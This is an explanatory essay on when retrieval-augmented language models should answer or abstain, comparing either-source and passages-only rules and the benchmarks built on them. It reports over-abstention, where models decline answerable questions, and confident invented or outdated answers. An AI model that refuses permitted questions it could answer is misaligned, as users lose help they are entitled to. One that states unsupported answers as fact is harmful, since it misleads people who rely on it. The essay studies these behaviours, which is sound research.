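# When a retrieval-augmented language model should say it does not know, and how to test whether it does

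## Two sources of knowledge and three possible replies

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step picks a few passages that seem relevant to a question from a collection of documents and adds them to a language model's prompt before the model replies. The collection may hold public web pages, a company's private files or a structured database. RAG is attractive because an operator can update the system by swapping documents, whereas changing what the model itself has learned takes more training. But the search often fails to find the answer, and the model can still write a fluent reply. A good system would sometimes reply "I don't know" instead. When it should do so depends on both the retrieved passages and what the model had already learned in training.

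### From question to reply

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. One neural network turned each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, and another did the same for the question. The search returned the few chunks whose vectors best matched the question's. BART, a text generator with 400 million parameters, then took the question and chunks as input and generated the answer. Later systems keep this design but use larger generators and combine search methods. For example, *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), a test built on the video game Minecraft, retrieves five passages by combining keyword and vector matching. Some systems also choose when to search again, as *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal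 of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) notes.

Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with no passages supplied. Nobody can look up a fact in the weights directly, so the evidence that it is there comes from what the model writes. For example, when Lewis and colleagues gave BART only the opening "The Sun" and no documents, it completed the title of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*, which must therefore have come from its weights. The definition is based on performance because a fact can leave some trace in the weights and still fail to come out when a user asks for it. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* addresses this problem of access.

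Retrieved knowledge is what the fetched passages state or directly imply. A passage can be on topic without containing the answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question asking which famous laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error code is supposedly named after. A passage explaining that 404 errors come from mistyped addresses and deleted pages is highly relevant but doesn't help answer the question, whereas one that mentions Room 404 at CERN does.

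### Right, wrong, or "I don't know"

A reply can be right, wrong, or an abstention, which states that the system lacks the answer. Thakur and colleagues asked several models how many armor points copper horse armor provides in Minecraft. The answer is 4, but the item entered the game's wiki in July 2025, after the document collection's cut-off. Gemma 4 31B abstained, replying that the context did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, working without passages, wrongly replied 8. Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed and gave its armor points as 0. This is a premise denial, which does not count as an abstention.

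Giving a model retrieved passages can make it answer wrongly more often. Rashtchian and Juan report that Google's Gemma model answered wrongly on 10.2% of questions with no context and on 66.1% with insufficient context. Some of that rise may come from harder questions, since search probably fails more often on obscure facts. Retrieval also does not always have this effect. In *DeclineCraft*, one round of retrieval significantly raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 of 40 combinations of model and thinking setting.

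Why prefer an abstention to a guess that might come off? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule that makes the trade explicit. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, where t is a confidence threshold that the test states in advance. A system with probability p of being right then expects

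p − (1−p) · t/(1−t)

from answering, and this is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point and at t = 0.9 it is 9. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) The rule also works backwards. If a mistake costs a user nine times what a right answer is worth, the user should want an answer only when the system is more than 90% likely to be right. A baker who hears "I don't know" about an allergen rule can look it up, while a baker who gets a confident wrong number may print it on a label.

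Most tests set no penalty for a wrong answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could raise a model's score but never lower it. Adding a search step does not change this, because the grading still rewards a guess whenever the search is inconclusive. Kalai and colleagues concede that even three categories of reply are too few, since people also hedge, leave out details or ask a question back.

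### One question in four cells

Rashtchian and Juan discuss the question "How many food allergens with mandatory labeling are there in the United States?" The answer has been nine since sesame joined the list in 2023. A newer model that learned of the change in training could give the right number unaided, but an older model's training text might stop before the change. A search might return a table of the nine allergens, or it might return a page about the symptoms of nut allergy.

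If the newer model gets the table, both sources support the answer and the reply should be "nine". If it gets the symptoms page, the question falls in the model-only cell, and the reply should still be "nine", because the model can answer without help. If the older model gets the table, the question falls in the passages-only cell, and the reply should again be "nine", even if the model's weights favour "eight". If the older model gets the symptoms page, neither source supports the answer and the system should abstain.

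These desired replies follow what can be called the either-source rule, which is to answer if either the model's own knowledge or the passages support the answer, and otherwise abstain. *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sets out the four cells and builds a training method on them. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues) uses the same division and gives an example of over-abstention, in which a system declines a question it could have answered. Asked when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended, a model that can name the day receives a passage about the first Olympic monobob event and replies "I don't know". The same reply is proper when the model cannot name the winner of the 2022 Citrus Bowl and the passage describes a different football game.

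*Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) rejects this rule, arguing that a model may use its own knowledge to help it read the passages but not as the basis for an answer. Under this view, the model should abstain in the model-only cell.

A model in the "neither" cell may still have an answer, but a wrong one. The older model probably has the number eight, which was correct until 2023, and may give it as confidently as the newer model gives nine. The tester puts the two models in different cells by comparing their answers with the correct one, which the system doesn't have.

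### The same question can change cells

"Unanswerable", in this sense, describes a question together with a particular model, retriever and document collection. Sun and colleagues sorted the same 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset, for two models from Meta:

| Cell | Desired reply (either-source rule) | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Answer | 204 | 442 |
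| Model-only | Answer | 40 | 122 |
| Passages-only | Answer | 2,125 | 1,887 |
| Neither | Abstain | 1,241 | 1,159 |

The passages support 2,329 of the questions for each model, as they should if the search results stay the same. The number of questions the model can answer alone rose from 244 for the older model to 564 for the newer one. The "neither" cell shrank by 82 questions, although the documents did not change. A dataset that labelled all 1,241 questions "unanswerable" based on the older model would therefore mislabel at least 82 of them for the newer one.

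The retriever matters in the same way, because a fact in the collection doesn't help the model if the search misses it. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their trained retriever with plain keyword matching over the same Wikipedia chunks, the share of Natural Questions answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 44.0% to 31.8% in one version of their system. In *DeclineCraft*, the default search retrieves the intended passage for 91.0% of the 700 answerable questions. For the other 63 or so, the collection contains the answer, but the model may not receive it unless another retrieved passage contains the same fact.

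Swapping the collection has the most visible effect. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices and other leadership posts whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one. The model and the wording of the questions stayed the same throughout. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 Wikipedia, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 Wikipedia. When the years did not match, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders.

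Other questions cannot be answered as asked, whatever the model or documents. "How many allergens must a label list?" is ambiguous until someone names a country. "Which allergen did the United States drop from its list when it added sesame?" rests on a false assumption. "Which food allergy is the worst to live with?" calls for an opinion. The useful replies here are a request for clarification, a correction or a statement that people differ, so a test that mixes such questions with missing-knowledge questions combines several skills in one score. Kalai and colleagues set ambiguous questions aside because the prompt and the reply do not contain enough information to show whether the reply was an error. False premises are the hardest to separate from missing knowledge. A system whose sources end in March 2025 cannot tell copper horse armor from an invented item, and Thakur and colleagues accordingly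 borrow a distinction between false assumptions and assumptions that the system cannot verify.

### What "honest" means here

Sun and colleagues divide honesty in a language model into self-knowledge, the ability to tell what it knows from what it does not, and self-expression, the ability to convey this in its reply. A retrieval system's reply is honest when it matches what the system has grounds for, either in its weights or in the retrieved passages. An honest reply can therefore be incorrect, and a dishonest one can be correct.

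A reply can be correct even when the model has no grounds for it. *DeclineCraft* includes questions such as whether new copper tools accept an enchantment that iron tools already accept. A model may guess correctly that they do, but Thakur and colleagues hold that it should abstain because nothing in its sources establishes the fact. In Sun and colleagues' training data for the neither cell, even the true answer is among the replies the model learns to avoid. They argue that rewarding an unsupported correct answer would encourage speculation.

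A reply can also be wrong even when the retrieved text supports it. If the search step fetches an old page that lists eight allergens and the system repeats that number, it has reported its evidence faithfully, but it could do better by adding a date. Thakur and colleagues recommend similar caution, saying that unless the user specifies a past version, the system should consider that the question may concern a time after its sources end.

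This standard and the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues disagree about the copper tools. A model that reasons from iron to copper might reasonably be 90% sure. With a threshold of 0.75, it should answer under their rule, but *DeclineCraft* counts the answer as a failure. Requiring grounds is easier to check, since a tester can search the documents for the fact, but requiring confidence is arguably closer to what a player wants. Most people would say "iron tools take it, so copper ones probably do", and neither scheme has a separate category for that reply.

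### From one paragraph to two sources

Researchers judged answerability by the supplied text before RAG existed. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which a system is given one Wikipedia paragraph and a question about it. Crowdworkers wrote 53,775 questions that the paragraph could not answer, making sure that each paragraph contained something that looked like an answer. On these questions, an abstention scored 1 and any other reply scored 0. The best system of the time reached 66.3 on F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, compared with 89.5 for people. A program that always abstained would have scored 48.9.

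One paragraph in SQuAD 2.0 reports a 2011 finding that a variant of the bacterium *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death. The question is who discovered *Y. pestis*. The correct response in SQuAD 2.0 is to abstain, which made sense for systems built only to select a stretch of words from the paragraph. A current language model may well name Alexandre Yersin from its weights, and a search step might fetch his biography.

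Researchers still use the older labelling, although it was made for a different set-up. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) reports that work on abstention in RAG typically marks a question "unknown" when the retrieved text lacks the answer. This assumes that a system cannot answer correctly in that case, but the first RAG system sometimes did. On Natural Questions, Lewis and colleagues found that it correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer, where a system that copies its answers from the documents would score zero. Some of those answers may have come from clues scattered through the passages and some may have been luck, so the figure does not measure parametric knowledge cleanly. But a grader who applied SQuAD 2.0's rule would have scored all of these correct answers as failures to abstain.

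## Choosing the rule: passages only, or either source

Before scoring an abstention, a tester has to decide which knowledge the system may use. The main alternative to the either-source rule is the passages-only rule, which lets the system answer only what the passages support, even if the model knows the answer. The two rules disagree only in the model-only cell, where the model knows the answer but the passages don't support it, and the passages-only rule calls for "I don't know". The choice therefore matters more when that cell is larger, and a tester can measure the cell's size only by labelling each question twice, once for the model and once for the passages.

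### Two boundaries and their union

Sun and colleagues define the two labels as sets of questions. Write M(q, P) for the model's reply to question q with passages P in its prompt, and C for a check that comes out True when a reply is correct. The model's knowledge boundary is

KB_param = { q : C(M(q, ∅)) = True }

where ∅ means that the prompt has no passages. Write r(q) for the passages that the search fetches for q, and golden(q) for the correct answer. The retriever's knowledge boundary is

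KB_r = { q : some passage p in r(q) contains golden(q) }

and the boundary of the whole system is the union of the two:

KB_rag = KB_param ∪ KB_r

In this notation, the either-source rule is to answer if q lies inside KB_rag and abstain otherwise. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a later training method for abstention, uses the same definitions and prescribes the same reply in each cell.

A question belongs to KB_param only if the model produces the answer without passages, but it belongs to KB_r whenever a passage contains the answer, even if the model fails to find it. Failing to recall a fact therefore puts the question outside KB_param, whereas misreading a good passage leaves the question answerable and counts as the model's error. Both definitions refer to the correct answer, so an outdated page with a wrong answer does not put a question inside KB_r.

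### What one label gets wrong

Sun and colleagues sorted the test questions in the trivia dataset TriviaQA for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. They placed 3,669 in the "both" cell, 1,978 in the model-only cell, 2,809 in the passages-only cell and 2,652 in the "neither" cell.

A tester who checked only the passages would mark 4,630 of these questions as unanswerable (1,978 + 2,652), although the model can answer 43% of them without the passages. A tester who checked only the model would mark 5,461 as unanswerable (2,809 + 2,652), although the passages support the answer to 51% of them. The main argument for two labels is that, if the system is meant to use both sources, either tester would penalise many correct answers and reward many needless abstentions.

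The argument is weaker for some models and datasets. The table gives the share of questions that the model can answer even though the passages do not support an answer, calculated from Sun and colleagues' counts.

| Dataset | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3% | 8% | 10% |
| WebQuestions | 8% | 11% | 10% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 43% | 37% |

On Natural Questions with the smallest model, checking only the passages mislabels 40 of 1,281 questions, too few to have much effect on anyone's conclusions. The share rises when the model can answer more questions on the subject from memory. Current models can answer far more trivia this way than LLaMA-2 could, so the share is probably higher today for public facts. It may be close to zero for a company's private files, which were not in any public model's training data. Checking only the model's memory is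 a poor choice throughout, since the passages support answers to 49% to 63% of the questions this check marks unanswerable.

The "neither" cell also shrinks more between models on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, it falls from 3,588 questions for the 7-billion-parameter model to 2,652 for the 13-billion-parameter one. However, the published counts for the larger model total 11,108, 205 fewer than the 11,313 for the smaller one. Based on the passage totals, at most 67 of the missing questions could belong in the "neither" cell, so it shrank by at least 869 questions, or about a quarter.

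### Training on one label or both

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the second label is useful by training three versions of a system based on LLaMA-2-7B. They trained one to abstain only when neither the passages nor the model had the answer, another whenever the passages lacked it, and the third whenever the model lacked it. They tested all three versions on 3,000 questions drawn at random from the three datasets. Accuracy here is the share of all questions on which the system either answers correctly or correctly abstains. The context utilization rate is the share of passages-only questions that the system answers correctly, and the denoise rate is the share of model-only questions that it answers correctly despite unhelpful passages.

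| Labels used in training | Accuracy | Context utilization rate | Denoise rate | Abstention precision | Abstention recall | Abstention F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 64.1 | 52.8 | 68.9 | 61.7 | 65.0 | 63.3 |
| Passages alone | 58.9 | 41.7 | 43.4 | 54.7 | 77.3 | 64.1 |
| Model alone | 45.8 | 23.1 | 39.3 | 49.0 | 71.1 | 58.0 |

Training with both labels gave the highest accuracy. The system trained on the passages label scored 0.8 points higher on abstention F1, which combines abstention precision (the share of its abstentions that were right) and abstention recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained). That difference, from a single training run, could easily be chance. The differences in recall and precision are larger and more informative. The passages-label system abstained on 77.3% of the unanswerable questions, against 65.0% for the system trained with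 both labels, but a larger share of its abstentions were needless.

The test scored all three systems by the either-source rule, which only the first had learned to follow. The system trained on the passages label lost marks for following a different rule, but this explains only part of the gap. The two kinds of training disagree only about model-only questions, which make up about 7% of the pool from which Sun and colleagues drew the test, so the difference in denoise rate on them is worth about 1.8 points of accuracy. Passages-only questions make up about 44% of the pool, and the difference in context utilization on them is worth about 4.8 points, even though both systems had learned to answer them. The published rates also imply that the system trained on the passages label abstained on about 48% of all questions, compared with 36% for the system trained on both. Much of its lower score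 therefore comes from a general tendency to abstain.

Scoring by the passages-only rule would favour the trailing system more, because it would count abstentions in the model-only cell as right and correct answers from memory as wrong. Sun and colleagues do not report how many abstentions fell in that cell. If each system abstained on the same fraction of the questions there that it did not answer correctly, the accuracy gap would shrink from 5.2 points to between 1.5 and 3.4. The system trained on both labels would probably still lead, although it was not trained on the passages-only rule.

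The third row is also odd. Training on the model label alone should teach a system to answer model-only questions, but that system answered fewer of them correctly than the one that had learned to abstain on them. The experiment supports training on both labels, but it does not isolate the effect of adding the second.

### The case for passages only

An operator may still have good reasons to forbid answers from memory. One is that readers can check an answer against a passage, while an answer from memory has no document behind it. It can at best be labelled as coming from memory, which is little use to a reader who needs a reference. Song, Sim and Bhardwaj (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, built this need for checkable answers into a score for RAG models, Trust-Score, and a training method, Trust-Align. The method teaches models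 to refuse correctly and cite well. On three datasets of questions that need long or multi-part answers, 26 of the 27 models trained with Trust-Align substantially outperformed competitive baselines.

Another reason is that the knowledge in a model's weights goes out of date. If the model's memory gives one number of allergens and the retrieved page gives another, the either-source rule requires whichever number is correct, but the system can detect only that the two disagree. Shin and colleagues make a related criticism, that earlier methods, including Divide-Then-Align, fail to distinguish weak retrieval from strong retrieval that contradicts a strong belief. The either-source rule is therefore a good way to score a reply but an incomplete instruction for producing one, whereas a system can follow the instruction "use the passage or abstain."

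In law, the relevant facts are often specific to one case, and general knowledge can't replace them. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continually training large models, includes a passages-only test and connects it to abstaining when case materials are incomplete. In one example, a passage gives the number of people who drove alone in 2009 but has carpooling figures only for 2015. Asked which group was larger in 2009, the model should reply "unknown". A lawyer would want the same reply to a question about a contract's missing schedule, even from a model trained on many similar contracts.

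A similar argument applies in medicine, where a plausible invented answer can do more harm than a missing one. Sun and colleagues tried their method on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, and the trained system abstained on only 52.1% of the questions that neither source could answer. In the general test, the system trained on the passages label was more cautious, attempting 22.7% of such questions compared with 35.0% for the system trained on both. Nobody has shown that this caution would carry over to medical questions, but an operator concerned above all about invented answers might accept the extra refusals.

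The passages can also be wrong, and under this rule the system has to follow them anyway. *Context-DPO* (2024) introduced a test, ConFiQA, that puts false names into passages stating facts about well-known subjects, such as who is head of state of the United Kingdom. A model passes by giving the false name. Sun and colleagues used the same dataset but treated the altered passages as noise, so the same reply would fail. Training on 4,500 of the items raised their system's accuracy on another 1,500 from 43.5% to 81.2%. The training and test passages were altered in the same way, so the system may not resist other kinds of falsehood as well. Still, the result shows that a system can learn to distrust some passages, which a strict passages-only rule would forbid.

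The better rule depends largely on who maintains the documents. A law firm that maintains its own files and must cite them has good reason to choose the passages-only rule. Under that rule, a general assistant that searches the open web would lose many correct answers and still repeat any errors in the passages it retrieved.

### What existing tests allow

Published tests differ on this choice, so a reader comparing their scores needs to know which rule each one uses. FaithEval (Ming et al., 2024) tests whether a model stays faithful to the text in its prompt. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a safety evaluation suite that includes it, FaithEval has 4,992 pairs of questions and passages. To be correct, the model must answer "unknown" when the passage lacks the answer, report the conflict when two documents contradict each other, and follow the passage when it goes against common sense.

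*HalluLens* (2025) lists eleven datasets that FaithEval draws on, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Some of FaithEval's "unanswerable" questions must therefore concern facts that a model knows, and answering them correctly counts as a failure. *HalluLens* also reports that models often go back to common knowledge when a passage contradicts it. This is a fault under the passages-only rule, but it might help a user when the passage is false.

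Thakur and colleagues describe how several other tests handle this choice. RefusalBench alters questions and passages and tells the model to answer only from what it receives. UAEval4RAG uses questions based on recent news that its database doesn't cover, and calls for answers grounded in the database. AbstentionBench includes questions whose answers changed after the models' knowledge cut-offs, and asks them without retrieval.

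| Test or method | What the model may use | When it should abstain |
|---|---|---|
| FaithEval | The supplied passages | The passages lack the answer |
| Trust-Align | The retrieved documents | The documents do not state the answer |
| RefusalBench | The supplied passages | The passages do not support an answer |
| UAEval4RAG (questions from news) | The database | The database lacks the answer |
| AbstentionBench (changed answers) | The weights | The answer changed after the model's cut-off |
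| Divide-Then-Align | The weights or the passages | Neither supports the answer |
| DeclineCraft | The weights and the passages together | Together they do not support the answer |

UAEval4RAG's rule resembles passages only, but the two can give different labels when the search fails. If the database contains the answer but the search misses it, the question is answerable according to the database and unanswerable according to the fetched passages. Labelling by the database tests the search and the model together, while labelling by the passages tests the model alone. AbstentionBench's questions about changed answers test whether a model says it does not know when its memory may be out of date. But once a search step fetches the new answer, the same question belongs in the passages-only cell and the system should answer it.

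Thakur and colleagues measured how much the instruction alone can change how often models decline to answer. They gave six open-weight models, in nine settings, one retrieved passage for each of 542 DeclineCraft questions. With RefusalBench's instruction to use only the passage, the models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. With an instruction that let them use their own knowledge, they declined 5% to 19% of the answerable ones.

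The single passage was the intended one for only 46% of the answerable questions, so this result does not prove that the context-only instruction makes models abstain too often. For most of the other answerable questions, the passages-only rule would require the model to abstain unless the passage happened to contain the needed fact. The same refusal could therefore be right under RefusalBench's rule and wrong under DeclineCraft's.

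Not all the extra attempts were useful. In a separate run, eight models were given one passage and allowed to use their own knowledge. Their average accuracy on the answerable questions was about 55%, counting partly correct answers as half, and they correctly abstained on between 18.3% and 82.7% of the unanswerable ones. That run used a different judge and did not count premise denials as abstentions, so the comparison with 93% to 99% is rough. Still, the permissive instruction probably led models to invent more answers as well as attempt more questions.

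A mismatch between the training and test rules can't explain every poor result. Thakur and colleagues tested a Trust-Align model with 3 billion parameters on DeclineCraft, with five passages per question, and it abstained on 395 of the 700 answerable questions. They point out that Trust-Align trains models for the passages-only rule, so an either-source test puts them at a disadvantage. But the search missed the intended passage for only about 63 questions. So the intended passage was in the prompt for at least 330 of the abstentions, and most of those would be errors under the passages-only rule too.

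### Telling reading from recall

A tester who chooses passages only still needs the model label, even though the rule disregards what the model knows, because without the label it is hard to tell whether a correct answer came from the passage. For LLaMA-2-13B on TriviaQA, the passages support 6,478 answers, and the model already knows 3,669 of them, so it could score 57% on the "answerable" questions without reading anything. For LLaMA-2-7B the figure is 34%, so the larger model could seem to be a much better reader merely because it has memorized more answers.

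The model label also helps to explain why a system failed to abstain. A system that correctly answers a model-only question has broken the passages-only rule by using its memory, while one that answers a question in the "neither" cell has usually made something up. A passages-only score counts both as the same error, although the first may call for a clearer instruction and the second for better recognition of missing knowledge. The tester can distinguish them by reporting the two cells separately, and can then score the same stored replies under either rule.

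A test can be designed to separate reading from recall. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) describes PFaithBench, which pairs each question with one passage that is sufficient to answer it and another that is not. The questions come from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, where each answer requires several facts; SQuAD, where it requires one; and ConFiQA. For the ConFiQA questions, the makers create the insufficient passage by removing the key information or making it vague, and keep everything else. A model that answers correctly with the sufficient passage and abstains with the other is probably reading, while one that answers correctly with both is probably recalling the fact or working it out from a clue left in the insufficient passage.

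The false passages in ConFiQA provide another check. If a model gives the false name, it must have got it from the passage, because it would hardly have invented the same one. This check still relies on knowing what the model remembers, because a model that had never learned the true fact would have no memory to override and could easily follow the passage. *Context-DPO* deals with this by choosing popular subjects, in the hope that every model knows them. Popularity is a convenient stand-in for the model label, but it does not show what a given model knows, as testing that model without passages would.

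### When each source has half the answer

The union of the two boundaries also leaves out some questions that the system can answer only by combining the model's knowledge with the passages. Suppose a baker asks whether a packaged biscuit containing tahini needs an allergen declaration in the United States. The older model has learned that tahini is made from sesame, but it has also learned the list of eight allergens, which omits sesame. It therefore answers "no" without passages, which puts the question outside KB_param. The search fetches the table of nine, which includes sesame but doesn't mention tahini. The question is outside KB_r too, because the passages don't explain what tahini is. The system can still correctly answer "yes" by combining the table with what the model has learned about tahini.

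In Sun and colleagues' notation, q belongs to neither set, but C(M(q, r(q))) = True. Under the union rule, the question therefore falls in the "neither" cell, and the model should abstain. Under their scoring, the correct answer would get no credit and would lower answer precision, because it would count as an attempt but not as a correct answer to an answerable question. Training on their data would also teach the model not to give that answer.

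The formula for KB_r has a related flaw, since it checks only whether a single passage contains the answer. Suppose the question is when the discoverer of *Y. pestis* was born. A page that gives Alexandre Yersin's date of birth without mentioning the bacterium contains the answer, so the formula counts the question as supported by the passages. But a reader who had only that page could not know it was about the right person. In practice, Sun and colleagues asked a language model whether the passages together contained or directly implied the answer. This is a better test than the formula, but it still leaves out what the answering model could add from its own knowledge.

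They did test the method on HotpotQA, whose questions need several facts, and reported that it could still abstain appropriately when the evidence was spread over several passages. The experiment doesn't settle the objection, because they still labelled each source separately. The published rates imply that about 40% of the test questions fell in the "neither" cell. Some of these may have had one fact in the passages and another in the weights, but the results don't show how many, because any answer to a question in that cell counts as a failure to abstain, whether it is correct or invented.

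The passages-only rule has the same difficulty. *Regime Boundary Alignment* separates interpreting a passage from supplying an answer, but knowing that tahini is made from sesame could count as either. Most people would call it ordinary reading, but with a rarer ingredient the model would be supplying a fact that the baker might want to check. A tester who chooses this rule has to decide how much background knowledge counts as reading, and should record the decision before scoring.

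A natural way to repair the either-source rule is to ask what the sources support jointly. Thakur and colleagues do this, saying that a system should abstain when "these sources together cannot support an answer". The answerable questions then include all those that either source can answer alone, plus questions like the baker's, which need both. This larger set is harder to measure, because a tester can't just run the system and label the questions it gets right as answerable. Lucky guesses would then count as knowledge, and any question the system wrongly declined would count as unanswerable, so the test could never detect a needless abstention.

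A more practical approach is to break each question in the "neither" cell into steps and check each step against both sources. If at least one source supports each step, the question is answerable under the joint rule. The baker's question has two steps: what tahini contains and which allergens a label must declare. The model supports the first, and the passages support the second. One-step questions don't need this check, because for them the joint set and the union are the same.

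## Finding out what the model knows without passages

To find out whether a question lies inside the model's knowledge boundary, testers ask it with no passages in the prompt and check the answer. One reply is weak evidence because language models usually choose each word partly at random, favouring likelier words, so the same prompt can produce the right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Testers therefore ask the question several times and count the correct answers.

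### Sampling and a threshold

Sun and colleagues and Shin and colleagues follow the same steps. They put the question to the model without passages and collect N answers, each with a different random seed. They mark an answer as correct if the reference answer appears in it. The question then counts as known if the share of correct answers exceeds a threshold δ:

(1/N) · Σ 1[C(aᵢ) = True] > δ

Here aᵢ is the i-th answer, and 1[…] equals 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not. Both papers set N to 10 and δ to 1.0.

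Sun and colleagues' formula has an extra "δ =" in front of the share, apparently by mistake, so δ stands for both the share and the threshold it has to exceed. The ">" sign matters more, because the threshold in both papers is 1.0 and a share can never exceed that. Read literally, neither paper's rule would label any question as known. Sun and colleagues report thousands of known questions, so their program presumably accepted a share equal to 1.0, which means ten correct answers out of ten.

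Counts this small are noisy. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and the tester requires more than half of ten answers to be correct. The question should fail, but the chance of getting at least six correct answers is

Σ (10 choose k) · 0.4ᵏ · 0.6¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 6 to 10,

which is about 17%. If the tester ran the procedure twice, the two labels would disagree about 28% of the time. With 100 answers instead of ten, the chance of a wrong "known" label falls to about 2%. The table gives the chance that a question passes three possible rules, assuming that the ten answers are independent.

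| How often the model is right | At least 1 of 10 | More than half of 10 | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 99% | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.6% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 35% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 90% |

Every rule has a range of accuracy where the label is close to a coin toss. For "all 10" that range is around 93%, so a model that answers a question correctly nine times in ten will usually fail. If the passages don't help either, the question goes into the "neither" cell, and the system loses marks for answering a question it would usually get right.

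A tester can use the penalty for wrong answers to choose δ. Under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, a system should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold t, so a tester who uses that rule could set δ equal to t. Requiring ten out of ten is roughly the same as setting t at 0.93, where a wrong answer loses about 14 times as many points as a correct answer gains. That may suit a medical system, but it is severe for a trivia test.

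### Grades of knowledge

A single threshold groups a question that the model answers correctly nine times in ten with one that it never answers correctly. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used four grades instead. They were studying how further training on unfamiliar facts affects a model, so they first had to find out which facts were unfamiliar. They tested PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from a public database of facts.

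For each question they used ten prompts, each with a different random set of four worked examples of the same kind of question. From each prompt they took one greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next word, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in all. The last column of the table shows the model's accuracy on separate test questions after fine-tuning (further training) on a natural mix of the four grades. They stopped fine-tuning when accuracy on held-out questions peaked.

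| Grade | Rule | Share of questions | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Every greedy answer is correct | 24% | 98.0% |
| Maybe known | Some greedy answers are correct | 23% | 67.6% |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers are ever correct | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | No answer is correct | 36% | 1.8% |

Judging by the accuracies, the grades seem to capture a real difference. The size of the "known" set depends heavily on the tester's threshold. If every greedy answer must be correct, 24% of the questions count as known, but if one correct answer in 170 is enough, 64% do.

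Gekhman and colleagues used the generous line because they wanted the unknown questions to be truly unknown, but it is too generous for a test of abstention. When the model was asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, its greedy answers included "film director" and "actor", and only some sampled answers gave the correct "journalist". A system that answers weakly known questions like this one will mostly be wrong, so these questions belong with the unknown ones for scoring. The "maybe known" questions are the borderline cases, and a tester could report them separately so that they don't decide the result.

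Gekhman and colleagues also compared their method with P(True), which needs less computation. P(True) shows the model the reference answer and measures the probability the model assigns to that answer being true. When both methods labelled the same share of questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered more of the questions P(True) had labelled unknown than of those their method had, so more of P(True)'s labels were probably wrong. Their own method's labels also got worse with fewer than ten prompts. Gekhman and colleagues call the comparison preliminary, and it covers only one model.

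### Agreement is not truth

These labels all require a reference answer, which a system in use doesn't have. Many methods for detecting errors therefore check whether repeated answers agree with one another. One of them, semantic entropy, puts answers that mean the same thing into one group and calculates

H = −Σ p_g · ln p_g

where p_g is the share of answers in group g. Ten answers that all mean "nine" give an entropy of zero, while five "nine" and five "eight" give 0.69. But the older model in the allergen example might reply "eight" ten times, which also gives zero. Agreement shows that an answer is stable, and a model can repeat an outdated or mistaken answer as steadily as a correct one.

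Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well error detectors catch wrong answers that a model gives consistently. They called an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 sampled answers all meant the same thing as the greedy one. They used four models and two question sets, and scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied from sample to sample, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

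The low scores follow almost from the definition, since a measure of disagreement cannot detect errors when all the answers agree. But self-consistent errors seem harder to tell from correct answers even using the model's internal activity. Tan and colleagues trained small networks, known as probes, to predict errors from this activity. When they trained and tested the probes on the same dataset, scores fell from 0.86–0.96 on varying errors to 0.75–0.86 on self-consistent ones. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, varying errors became much rarer as size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly.

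Sun and colleagues tried a similar check in a full RAG system based on LLaMA-2-7B. The system abstained unless one answer received more than five of ten votes. It abstained on only 16.3% of the questions in the "neither" cell. On the rest, it gave an answer that, according to the labels, neither source supported. Some of those answers may have been correct, because the ten-out-of-ten rule also puts questions that the model usually gets right in that cell.

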